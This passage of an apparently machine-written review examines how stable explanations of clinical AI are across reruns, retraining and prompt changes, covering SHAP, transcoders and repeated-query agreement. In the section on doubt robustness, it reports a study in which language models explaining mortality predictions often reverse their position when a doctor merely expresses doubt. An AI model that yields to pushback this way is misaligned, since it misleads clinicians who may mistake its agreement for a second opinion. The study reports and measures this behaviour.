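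Lindsey and colleagues also made graphs for 200 harmful requests, ranked the features by their average influence, and found several dozen that were consistently influential when Claude refused. A hospital could in principle do the same with 200 patients and look for features that recur whenever a model advises against a drug. Lindsey and colleagues leave that kind of systematic study of medical reasoning to future work. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended the general method, according to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts tools for studying the insides of language models.

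The same path may not show up in every run, even for one type of task. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell from the graphs alone whether Claude doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacks features for some of the planned words.

According to Arora and colleagues, researchers have yet to investigate whether a circuit supports generalizations about other outputs. Their system groups features across many prompts and has a language model describe each group. A second model then uses the description to predict how strongly the group pushes each candidate token up or down. On questions about state capitals, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.65 when people wrote the descriptions. This small test of simulatability is fairly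 lenient because the system scores several candidate descriptions on the prompts they came from and keeps the best.

The choice of tool can also change the explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model whose true circuit is known. A cross-layer transcoder can replace a long chain of steps with a sum of short ones that produces the same output, and the usual penalty for using too many features encourages this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that, in real language models, cross-layer transcoders and transcoders trained layer by layer sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behavior.

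One tool might show the pregnant patient's blood pressure leading to preeclampsia and then to a question about her vision, while another might show it leading straight to the question through a learned association. A doctor would draw different conclusions from these two explanations about how the model would handle an unusual patient. The suppression experiment supports the first explanation for this prompt, because suppressing the diagnosis changed the answer.

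Both kinds of transcoder also start training from random weights. Retraining one from different starting weights would show how far its features depend on chance, much as retraining a classifier does for feature attributions. Comparing the two kinds can't show this, because their designs also differ.

Even if the features are the same, a model may have several ways of reaching one answer. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, a philosophical survey of this research, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that outputs come from coalitions of parallel mechanisms. More than one coalition can be enough for a task, and none has to be indispensable. If they are right, an accurate account of the mechanisms behind one recommendation may not hold for another case in which the model gives the same advice. Lindsey and colleagues saw something similar in their medical examples, where logical steps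 ran alongside many rules of thumb, some more clinically sound than others.

### Clinical models when the prompt changes

Several medical studies examine a model's internal features while changing the wording or format of a prompt. They mostly use sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's hidden states as a small number of active features, whereas a transcoder approximates the step from one hidden state to the next.

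Language models that decide how urgently a patient needs care can get different scores on the same cases depending on whether they answer in free text or pick from a list. *Internal Representation, Not Clinical Knowledge* examined this in three open models, Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Gemma 3. The same medical features were active on the clinical text shared by both formats. The study attributes the apparent errors to the output format and the decision process. If so, a doctor could see the right clinical features in the model and still not know which answer it would give.

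When a model is run repeatedly on the same patient, the features on the patient's record stay the same, like the hidden states that semantic entropy probes read, even if one run recommends the drug and another advises against it. An explanation based only on those features would not change between runs, so it could not distinguish the two, though it might still show that the model is likely to give conflicting recommendations for this patient.

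Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) tested GPT-5, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B on physician-validated cancer cases, using 355 systematic alterations. Changing only the prompt's format shifted staging accuracy by over 50%. The models also gave definite stages when the record had too little information to determine one. These tests all change the input, so they don't measure how often an unaltered case would get two different stages if it were run twice.

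To look inside MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, Modi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a billion tokens from 50,000 clinical notes in MIMIC-IV. In MedGemma, the most active features encoded which word appeared, while weaker ones encoded its meaning in context. In OpenBioLLM, the information was spread evenly. An explanation that lists MedGemma's strongest features might therefore include "metastasis" for a note that says there is none. The same type of explanation could work better on OpenBioLLM, so a hospital should test it on the model it uses. Modi and colleagues make a similar recommendation about safety checks, because retrieval-based fixes affected the two models differently.

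A model can answer paraphrased questions consistently because it isn't using the image. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested six medical models that take both images and text on paraphrased questions about chest X-rays. Between 8% and 58% of the answers flipped, depending on the model. But models given only the text could also have low flip rates, because they answered from what is usually true. Some models that paid more attention to the diseased area were more sensitive to paraphrasing. In MedGemma 4B, the researchers found a single feature whose activity was correlated with how the prompt framed the question. Such a feature could show a doctor that the phrasing is influencing an answer, but it would be equally active in every run with the same phrasing.

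### A language model explaining another model's prediction

In the third method, one model predicts and another explains. *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, used predictions of whether patients in the MIMIC-III dataset would die in hospital. The researchers asked language models to explain a risk prediction and say whether they agreed with it, then sent a message expressing doubt. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often reversed their position. Models trained to reason did better, but their stability was still limited.

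Suppose the first model gives an 80-year-old man a high risk of death. The language model's first response supports this prediction, citing his age and falling blood pressure. When the doctor asks whether it is sure, it replies that his blood pressure has responded to treatment and that the risk seems too high. The first model has not run again, so its prediction is unchanged, and the doctor would be mistaken to treat the second response as new information about that prediction.

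For that reason, the pilot tests the explainer and provides little evidence about how stable the mortality predictions are. It also differs from running the explainer twice, because the follow-up contains the first answer and the doctor's objection, so the two responses are not independent. A model that gives the same explanation in 100 separate runs could still drop it every time someone objects, and a model that explains the prediction differently on each run could keep to each explanation when challenged.

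Some reversals might also be corrections. If the predicted risk was wrong, a reversal helps the doctor, even though a stability test would count it as a failure. But the pilot's other main finding was that the language models relied heavily on the prediction they were given rather than the patient's actual outcome, and the researchers conclude that this makes the explanations less faithful. If "faithful" only means reflecting what produced the prediction, agreeing with a wrong prediction does not in itself make an explanation unfaithful. The danger is that a language model may produce reasons for whatever number it receives, and a doctor could mistake its agreement for a second opinion.

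Doubt is common in real consultations, so the pilot's test is practical. But to attribute a reversal to the doubt, researchers need to know how often the model would reverse anyway. They could send a neutral follow-up, such as a request to restate the assessment, in a random half of the conversations and compare the reversal rates. If they ran each conversation several times, they would also learn whether the explainer reverses under doubt on the same patients for whom its runs already disagreed before the doubt was raised.

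## Feature attributions when the explanation or the training is repeated

A conventional classifier always returns the same risk estimate for the same record, so researchers who study its explanations rerun the explanation method or retrain the model instead of repeating the query.

### How SHAP scores a feature

SHAP is the most popular way to explain tree-based models in healthcare, according to *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023). SHAP uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Here the players are the patient's features, and the winnings are the difference between her predicted risk and an average risk.

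A feature's score is the change in the prediction when the software adds that feature to a group of others, averaged over every possible group:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here [d] is the set of all d features, S is a group (or coalition) that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the features in S have the patient's own values. The factorials weight the groups as if features were added one at a time, with every order equally likely. A classifier needs a value for every feature, so the software fills in those outside S from other people's records, known as the background, and averages the resulting predictions.

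Suppose a model predicts sepsis risk from lactate and blood pressure. The predicted risk is 60% if lactate is high and blood pressure is low, 24% if only lactate is high, 20% if only blood pressure is low, and 4% if both are normal. The patient has high lactate and low blood pressure. The table gives v(S) for two backgrounds in which everyone has normal blood pressure.

| Patient's own values used | Everyone in the background has normal lactate | Two in ten have high lactate |
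|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 8% |
| Lactate only | 24% | 24% |
| Blood pressure only | 20% | 28% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

With the first background, adding lactate raises the prediction by 20 points if the software adds it first and by 40 if it adds it after blood pressure, so lactate scores the average, 30. Blood pressure raises it by 16 or 36 points and scores 26. The two scores add up to 56, the difference between the patient's 60% and the background's 4%. With the second background, lactate scores 24 and blood pressure 28, so blood pressure now ranks first. The prediction is still 60%, and both sets of scores are correct, because they compare the patient with different people.

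Software often draws the background at random from the training data. In this example, the two scores are equal when exactly one in ten background patients has high lactate. If that is also the rate in the training data, random samples of 100 patients will fall above and below it about equally often, so each feature will have the higher score about equally often.

The scores can also vary by chance because, with many features, the software has to estimate them from a sample of groups. Two features form only four groups, counting the empty one, but eight form 256 and thirty form more than a billion.

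### Explaining the same prediction again

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters. One of their four main datasets was medical, covering 392 women of Pima Indian heritage, with eight features and diabetes as the outcome. The other three concerned credit or income. They trained five types of model, from decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every test prediction five times, each time with a new background of 100 records. SHAP's tutorials commonly use that number.

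Each pair of explanations was compared on the overall distance between the two sets of scores, whether the same three features came top, and how closely the full rankings agreed, with more weight given to the top ranks. Differences between randomly generated explanations served as the baseline for judging whether a difference was large.

The distance between scores almost never exceeded the random benchmark, so the explanations looked stable by the first measure. But for FT-Transformer, the top three features differed in 30% of pairs on the diabetes data and in 49% on the largest credit dataset. When several features have nearly equal scores, small changes can reorder them. Many users see a ranked list, but a hospital that checked only the distance could miss these differences.

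In the diabetes data, the top-ranked feature was more stable than the top three. For 11% of the women, the five explanations did not all have the same top feature, compared with 68% of people in the largest credit dataset. The top feature was less stable in a second medical dataset, on heart arrhythmia, which had 278 features. There, the top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs and the top three in 78% to 84%.

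The software could evaluate all 256 groups in the diabetes data, so the variation there came from the background. When Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training patients as the background, the variation fell to almost zero. On the largest credit dataset, increasing the background from 100 records to 1,600 reduced the changes in the top three from 49% to 19%. A hospital with a small model can therefore remove much of this instability by using more background records, though the computation takes longer.

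Confident predictions did not always have stable explanations. Explanations generally varied more for predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 than for those of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. But for some models on the largest credit dataset, explanations varied more for the confident predictions. On a smaller credit dataset, a model gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, and two explanations of that prediction shared none of their top three features. That applicant was an extreme case, as the median applicant had three features that were in the top three in at least four of five explanations.

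Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random background with 100 summary records made by K-means, which groups similar people and represents each group by its center. Repeated explanations then hardly changed. However, a summary record may not match any real person, and a different background changes what the scores measure. The researchers were trying to approximate the explanations computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on the largest credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 89% of comparisons with the summary records, against 6% with random backgrounds.

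In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) audit explanations of retinal photographs in terms of three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. They divided each of 40 photographs into about seven regions and made 50 altered copies of it by blacking out different combinations of regions. They then fitted a small model to predict how each concept's score responded. Seven regions allow 127 combinations that leave at least one region visible, so a repeat with a different 50 could produce a different explanation. It therefore makes sense that one of their five tests of an explanation is consistency across repeated runs.

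The concept scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and separately from a vision-language model, which may score the same photograph differently when queried again. Anyone repeating the audit would need to save the vision-language model's original responses, or they could mistake a change in the model for a change in the explanation.

In another test, they added a date or an NHS logo to the photograph. With the date added, explanations of MedSAM's output for the optic disc overlapped almost completely with the originals, at 0.96 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the logo added, the overlap for blood vessels was only 0.25 to 0.43. Because this test changes the input, MedSAM's response may have changed too, and the new explanation could accurately reflect that change.

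In the SHAP experiments, each new explanation was of the same prediction from the same model, so the outputs of two runs would agree 100% of the time however much the explanations differed. The instability is entirely in the explanation, though a doctor who sees lactate ranked first in one explanation and blood pressure in the next might conclude that the model's prediction for her patient is unstable.

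It could still mislead her about what the model would output if the patient improved. In the sepsis example, returning lactate to normal lowers the predicted risk by 40 points, and correcting blood pressure lowers it by 36. The second background ranks blood pressure first, which suggests that correcting blood pressure would lower the risk more.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how the scores and ranks vary over several explanations. This can be slow for a large dataset. Computing one explanation for each of 9,000 people took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. But five explanations for a single patient would take under a minute, which is fast enough for many clinical decisions.

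### Training the same model again

Retraining a model can change its output as well as its explanation. In 2023, Brankovic and colleagues used records from major Australian hospitals to predict whether adults on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours and whether children would be readmitted within 30 days. They ran each algorithm five times to allow for chance in training, and examined SHAP explanations of a neural network and of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

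One measure was whether a feature kept the same sign, meaning it consistently raised or consistently lowered the predicted risk. For readmission, average sign agreement was 0.97 for the leading feature, 0.75 for the top five and 0.41 for all features. A doctor could therefore trust the direction of the leading feature more than that of a feature far down the list. These figures don't show how much the predicted risk changed for the same child.

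To measure that movement directly, Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each model 100 times and recorded the risk each version predicted for the same 10,000 test cases. They drew new training data for each run in one condition, and in the other kept the data fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of the training cases.

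They summarized each patient's results with two numbers. The empirical prediction interval width is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of her predicted risks. The empirical decision flip rate is the proportion of pairs of retrained models that put her on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. For example, if four of the 100 models disagree with the other 96, the flip rate is 7.8%. Subtracting the flip rate from 1 gives the proportion of pairs that agree.

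The table shows results from simulated data, where the researchers knew each case's true risk. The last two columns are averages for cases with a true risk of 40% to 50%, just below the decision threshold of about 53%. The training data stayed the same throughout.

| Model | Training cases | Accuracy | Width of the risk range | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 500 | 74.1% | 0 points | 0% |
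| Logistic regression, randomized training | 500 | 74.0% | 8.3 points | 5.9% |
| Two-layer neural network | 500 | 73.3% | 13.7 points | 6.2% |
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 5,000 | 74.0% | 0 points | 0% |
| Logistic regression, randomized training | 5,000 | 74.0% | 10.5 points | 10.1% |
| Two-layer neural network | 5,000 | 74.0% | 9.3 points | 6.9% |

Accuracy typically varied by only about 0.1 points from one retraining to the next, so a hospital that monitored accuracy would have seen nothing unusual. But a patient near the threshold could have received a risk estimate of 42% from one version and 52% from another.

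Miller and Blume emphasize that flexible models such as neural networks are less stable than logistic regression. The table partly supports this, but also shows that the training procedure matters. With 5,000 training cases, a six-parameter logistic regression with randomized training varied slightly more than a network with 33,841 parameters. Deterministic training eliminated the variation between seeds.

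The abstract also describes the variation from random seeds as comparable to that from drawing new training data. This fits the results with 5,000 training cases better than those with 500. With 500 cases, the neural network in the table had a range of 49.1 points for new data and 13.7 for new seeds alone. With 5,000, the ranges were 15.4 and 9.3 points.

The researchers then predicted death within 30 days for real patients in GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attack. Neural networks again varied more than logistic regression, with much of the variation among high-risk patients. The decision threshold was near 7%, about the share of patients who died, so high-risk patients usually stayed above it. A patient whose predicted risk moved between 25% and 40% would get the same decision from every version of the model, though her doctor might not know which risk estimate to give her.

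Hwang and colleagues compared how retraining the model and using new background data each affect SHAP rankings. Retraining generally changed the rankings more on the diabetes data and the smaller credit dataset, while new background data changed them more on the two larger datasets. The retraining results need a different interpretation because a retrained model may use different features, in which case an unchanged explanation would be wrong.

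### Whether stable accuracy is enough

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that no one should call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They trained three neural networks to classify chest X-rays as normal or as showing one of four conditions. They used two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to produce heat maps of the regions that mattered most to the classification.

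The study compared heat maps from an early and a late stage of each network's training. It included only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so that corrected mistakes could not explain changes in the heat maps. An overlap of 1 means the highlighted regions were identical.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
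| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks like the most stable network when the heat maps come from LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does when they come from Grad-CAM++. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise either network as having the more stable explanations by choosing which method to report. The experiment compares two stages of one training run, so it can't show how much the heat maps would differ between two complete retrainings. It also didn't test SHAP.

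Other data support Elangovan and Ting's general claim. In Brankovic and colleagues' deterioration models, the explanation methods all ranked the same feature first for 84% of patients but had the same top two for only 20%. For readmission, the figures were 55% and under 1%. The choice of background alone changed how stable the SHAP explanations were, which suggests going further than Elangovan and Ting do and specifying the settings as well as the method in any claim of stability.

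Elangovan and Ting also answer the objection that a change in the highlighted region is clinically irrelevant if accuracy is stable. All three networks ended with an AUC above 0.99. On this view, a hospital needs correct diagnoses, and explanations are mainly useful to engineers looking for faults.

They reply that regulators and clinicians regard trustworthy explanations as a condition for using these systems, and cite guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and surveys of clinicians. They argue that a doctor who sees different parts of the lung highlighted for the same disease will lose trust, even if every diagnosis is right. When several networks are equally accurate, they want hospitals to prefer the one whose explanations are stable across methods.

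The reply is good evidence that clinicians want dependable explanations, but the experiment involved no clinicians and did not measure harm. An unstable heat map is unlikely to affect a patient if nobody acts on it. The instability matters more if a radiologist uses the map to decide where to look, or if a ward doctor treats whichever cause the explanation ranks first.

Miller and Blume's results also contradict the objection's assumption that stable accuracy means stable predictions. Even a hospital that cares only about outputs should therefore check whether retraining changes individual patients' predicted risks. But this check doesn't require explanations, so it doesn't support Elangovan and Ting's case for making explanations stable.

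Stability alone is also a poor goal. Elangovan and Ting cite earlier work showing that some heat-map methods act as edge detectors and respond little to what the model has learned. Such a method would highlight the outline of the ribs before and after any retraining, so it would do very well on a stability test even though the radiologist would learn almost nothing about the model from it.

### Agreeing on the concepts before training

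In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose building the explanation into the model before training starts. They work at Guide Labs, which developed the model they describe. They point out that equally accurate models can produce contradictory explanations of the same input. Tools for inspecting a finished model can add further variation. The paper cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds find different features.

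Their model, Steerling-8B, is a general language model with a layer of named concepts just before its output. It takes these from a library of more than 33,000. The score of each candidate token is then a sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where ℓ_y is the score of token y, φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the remainder that no concept accounts for. Every model produced by the same training procedure would share the concept library, this way of adding up contributions, and a standard way of representing missing input. Steerling-8B regularly sees hidden tokens during training, so an explanation can hide part of the input without having to fill the gap from a background sample.

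A fixed set of concepts would make explanations from different training runs easier to compare, but it would not make them the same. Suppose two clinical models that share these concepts both advise against the kidney patient's drug. "High potassium" might contribute most of the score for "withhold" in one model, and "weak kidneys" might in the other. A doctor could see where the two models differ, which is hard when each model has its own unnamed features.

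The same label could still cover different information in different runs. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Similarly, "high potassium" might also carry information about age in one training run but not in another. Training a small version several times and comparing the contributions on the same prompts would show how much the runs share. Like an attribution graph, though, the sum explains only one token at a time.

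Steerling-8B's developer reports that the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is not a clinical result. It suggests that the added structure need not severely reduce a model's performance, but a hospital would want to see results on its own patients before accepting any loss of accuracy in exchange for explanations that can be compared.

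### From one trained model to another

Suppose a hospital trains its sepsis model twice on data in which high lactate and low blood pressure almost always occur together. The first model gives a risk of 60% when lactate is high and 10% otherwise. The second gives 60% when blood pressure is low and 10% otherwise. Both models output 60% for a patient with both signs, but their explanations contradict each other because SHAP attributes the first prediction entirely to lactate and the second entirely to blood pressure.

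The next patient has high lactate and normal blood pressure. The first model outputs a risk of 60% and the second 10%. A doctor who had learned from the first model's explanations that lactate drives the risk would confidently expect 60% from the second. The explanations were accurate for the first model, but she wrongly assumed that the retrained model worked the same way.

One model's attribution could still help forecast another's output. Retrained models may tend to disagree about patients whose predicted risk depends on a single unusual laboratory value. An attribution could help identify these patients, much as a hedge in a rationale could help identify borderline ones. To test this, researchers could compute SHAP scores for one of Miller and Blume's 100 models and see whether the scores improve forecasts of the other 99 models' outputs.

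As with rationales, the forecaster should have the record and the first model's predicted risk whether or not she sees the attribution. Otherwise she might succeed just because the total of the SHAP scores largely reveals that risk. The risk alone may help her a lot, since nearly all the conflicting decisions in the simulation with 5,000 training cases and fixed data concerned cases with true risks between 40% and 60%, on either side of the threshold.

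A hospital could also keep several retrained versions of the model and run each patient's record through all of them. Training them takes time, but running them takes little computation. Explaining one diabetes prediction with 256 groups and 100 background records can require 25,600 calls to the model, whereas running the record through 100 retrained models takes 100 calls and shows how much the patient's predicted risk depends on chance in training.

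## How often a repeated query changes a clinical answer

A hospital can see how much a language model's answers vary by submitting the same record again. Yeh and colleagues did this with their synthetic kidney patients. Ma, Xue and colleagues (*Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, 2026) did it with the records of people about to have a knee replaced, asking ChatGPT to help doctors prepare to discuss costs. Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (*Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, 2026) repeated yes-or-no questions about HIV drugs. D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (*Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, 2026) repeated multiple-choice questions about children's hormone disorders. The table also includes Shyr and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who measured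 properties of the text rather than the final answer.

| Study | Models | Temperature | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 3 | All runs agreed in 60% to 89% of cases |
| Ma and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | Undisclosed (web page) | 3 | Two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of labels |
| Prosperi and colleagues | GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, Granite, Mistral and Mixtral | Default | 5 | Kappa of 0.32 to 0.96 |
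| D'Amario and colleagues | Six small medical models | 0; then 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 | 1 per prompt wording; then 10 | Best model gave the same answer to 64% of questions under two wordings |
| Shyr and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2-1B | 0.5 | 100 | Scores for similarity of meaning and certainty of tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Default (web page) | 3 | Intraclass correlation of −0.400 to 0.429 for quality scores |

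The newest model in the table is ChatGPT-5.5, tested in May 2026, so the figures don't cover models released in the second half of 2026. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from early 2026, but DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025. The HIV study and the study by Shyr and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and the small medical models were adapted from general models of the same period.

### Kidney medication at temperature 0

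In the kidney study, each model had to say which of three classes of kidney-protecting drugs a patient was missing, if any. Yeh and colleagues compared only the set of missing classes, ignoring wording and dose. Grok 4.1 Fast gave the same set in all three runs for 89 of the 100 patients, GPT-5.4 for 82, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 81 and DeepSeek R1 for 60.

A doctor who has one answer wants to know whether one more run would match it, which is a less demanding test than whether three runs all match. When the three runs did not all match, two agreed and one differed, except in five DeepSeek cases where all three differed. Based on these counts, two runs picked at random would match in about 93% of cases for Grok, 88% for GPT-5.4, 87% for Gemini and 72% for DeepSeek.

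Someone who always predicted that the second run would repeat the first would be right in 93% of Grok's cases and 72% of DeepSeek's without reading an explanation. An explanation could therefore improve the prediction in at most the remaining 7% and 28% of cases. The real room for improvement is smaller because some of the variation is random and can't be predicted.

When two runs differed, they usually had nothing in common. Yeh and colleagues also calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair of runs, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. If one run lists two missing drugs and another lists only one of them, the pair scores 0.5. The averages were 0.93 for Grok, 0.88 for GPT-5.4, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.74 for DeepSeek. These are close to the exact-match rates above, so partial overlaps must have been rare. In a more typical disagreement, one run would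 list a missing drug and the other would list none.

The study's main results use the majority answer from the three runs. In 18 cases, one of GPT-5.4's runs disagreed with the other two, so a hospital that queried it once per patient would get the minority answer about 6% of the time. For DeepSeek, the figure would be about 12%, and another 5% of cases had no majority answer.

Apart from one Gemini call, each model's answers came from a single hosting company, so switching between hosts can't explain the variation. But DeepSeek ran only on Novita's servers and Grok only on xAI's, so the difference between them could come from the models or from how the hosts run them. Yeh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that DeepSeek's long reasoning gives tiny numerical differences more chances to change the answer.

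### Equal scores with different answers

Repeated runs, like retrained models, can get the same overall score and still give different answers for individual patients. An invented example with five patients shows how.

| Patient | Correct answer | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sepsis | Sepsis | No sepsis |
| B | Sepsis | No sepsis | Sepsis |
| C | Sepsis | Sepsis | Sepsis |
| D | No sepsis | No sepsis | No sepsis |
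| E | No sepsis | No sepsis | No sepsis |

Each run is right for four of the five patients, finds two of the three sepsis cases, and raises no false alarms. But the two runs give opposite answers for patients A and B, so they agree on only 60% of patients.

High accuracy limits how often two runs can disagree. If two runs each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for a share a of patients, and a is at least one half, they must agree on at least 2a − 1 of the patients. That minimum is 90% when accuracy is 95%, and 60% when accuracy is 80%. With more than two possible answers, the same minimum applies, but two runs with accuracy below 50% could disagree on every patient.

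In the knee-replacement study, Ma and colleagues chose 24 of their 80 patients for repeated runs. They picked patients with short, medium and long lists of topics to discuss, rather than sampling at random. In one task, ChatGPT had to say whether each of 17 cues, such as diabetes or a severe knee deformity, was present in the record. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cues and false ones, was 0.893, 0.896 and 0.904 in the three runs. Any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of the labels, and 24 of the 408 labels changed at least once.

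The agreement percentage would be lower if it counted patients instead of labels. The first two runs differed on 14 labels, which could all belong to one patient or be spread over 14 of the 24. The kidney study used a stricter standard, requiring the whole set for a patient to match. Its 82% for GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-5.5's 96% on single labels therefore don't show that the newer model is more stable.

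In the other task, ChatGPT wrote a checklist of cost-related topics for the doctor to raise, and the researchers compared it with 180 items that experts had judged necessary. The three runs covered 149, 151 and 150 of them, but only 126 items appeared in all three. A doctor who used the second run instead of the first would have lost 14 necessary topics and gained 16 others.

The researchers also classed some statements as safety problems, such as reassurance that extra costs were unlikely for a patient with a severely deformed knee. These statements affected three patients in the first run, four in the second and three in the third. The classification changed between runs for three of the 24 patients, so a doctor would have to read each new checklist even after finding nothing wrong with an earlier one.

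D'Amario and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the prompt. They used 91 questions from a self-assessment program for specialists, each with five options, and set the temperature to 0. The best model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, scored 35% with each of two prompts with slightly different syntax, but it chose the same option on only 64% of questions, so about 33 answers changed. When the researchers removed the letters A to E from the options, accuracy was 33% and only 48% of the answers matched those to the original prompt. With four wrong options per question, many of these changes could have been from one wrong answer to another, which would not affect accuracy.

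They also ran the best models on a second computer. Accuracy was stable, but the answers shifted by a statistically significant amount. They attribute this to different builds of CUDA, the software that runs calculations on Nvidia's chips. The second computer also had a different chip, so the comparison can't show whether the software or the chip caused the shift. A hospital that tests a model on one machine and installs it on another would need to compare the answers patient by patient to detect such a shift, because accuracy could stay the same.

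### Scores for repeatability and reproducibility

All the comparisons so far treat two answers as either the same or different. Classifying answers this way is harder with a page of free text, where two runs may express the same diagnosis in different words. Shyr and colleagues propose scores for semantic consistency, which concerns the meaning of the text, and internal stability, which concerns the token probabilities behind it. They calculate both kinds of score for repeatability and, across their five prompts, for reproducibility.

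For semantic repeatability, a separate model converts the text of each run r into a list of numbers, e_r, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions, which the cosine measures on a scale from −1 to 1. The score averages the cosine over all pairs of R runs and rescales it to between 0 and 1:

$$S_{\text{rpt}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\cos(e_r, e_s)\right)$$

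Internal repeatability uses entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and highest when many tokens are equally likely. At position i of run r, with π(v) the probability of token v among the k most likely tokens, the entropy is

$$H_{r,i} = -\sum_{v}\pi_{r,i}(v)\log_2 \pi_{r,i}(v)$$

Averaging over all positions gives H_r for the run, and averaging over runs gives the score:

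$$H_{\text{rpt}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log_2 k}\cdot\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} H_r$$

The reproducibility scores compare P prompts by their averages. If ē is the average embedding for a prompt and H̄ its average entropy, then

$$S_{\text{rpd}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{P(P-1)}\sum_{p<q}\cos(\bar e_p, \bar e_q)\right)$$

$$H_{\text{rpd}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log_2 k}\cdot\frac{2}{P(P-1)}\sum_{p<q}\left|\bar H_p - \bar H_q\right|$$

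A repeatability score can be high even when runs often give opposite clinical answers. Suppose a rationale for the invented kidney patient has 300 tokens, and the model is certain of every token except one, where it chooses "start" with probability 0.6 or "withhold" with probability 0.4. The entropy at that token is 0.97, but the average over all 300 is about 0.003. With k set to 30, as in the study, internal repeatability is 0.999, yet two runs give opposite advice 48% of the time. Semantic repeatability can also be high when the advice differs, because two long texts about the same patient can have similar embeddings even if one recommends the drug and the other advises against it.

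The reproducibility scores can also hide a reversal. If the model recommends the drug in 90% of runs under one prompt and advises against it in 90% under another, the entropy at that choice is identical, so internal reproducibility would be the same for both prompts at that point.

The scores can still be informative alongside a plain count of changed answers. Shyr and colleagues applied them to 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 patients from a national program for undiagnosed diseases, in a total of 912,000 runs. For ChatGPT-4, a prompt that asked for Bayesian reasoning (starting from a prior probability and updating it with each finding) produced responses with more consistent meanings than the other prompts. GPT-4o-mini had much lower internal repeatability with that prompt and with a plain step-by-step prompt. So a hospital can't assume that a prompt that makes one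 model more consistent will do the same for another.

Llama 3.2-1B, the smallest model, had the highest semantic reproducibility. The researchers suggest that its limited capacity stops it from overfitting to particular prompts. Alternatively, it might write similarly generic text whatever the prompt, which would be consistent but not much use to a doctor.

Wang and colleagues used another measure that is easy to misread, the intraclass correlation. They asked each chatbot six general questions about a child's risk of obesity, three times each, and two doctors scored every response from 0 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy and cultural fit. The intraclass correlation is high when scores differ between questions but stay the same across repeated runs of one question. It ranged from −0.400 for DeepSeek to 0.429 for Gemini, and was near or below zero for most models.

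They caution that a negative intraclass correlation doesn't mean the responses were random. DeepSeek averaged 2.00 on five questions and 2.33 on the other, so the questions differed too little to give a stable estimate. A chatbot that scored 2 on every run of every question would be perfectly repeatable, but its intraclass correlation would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

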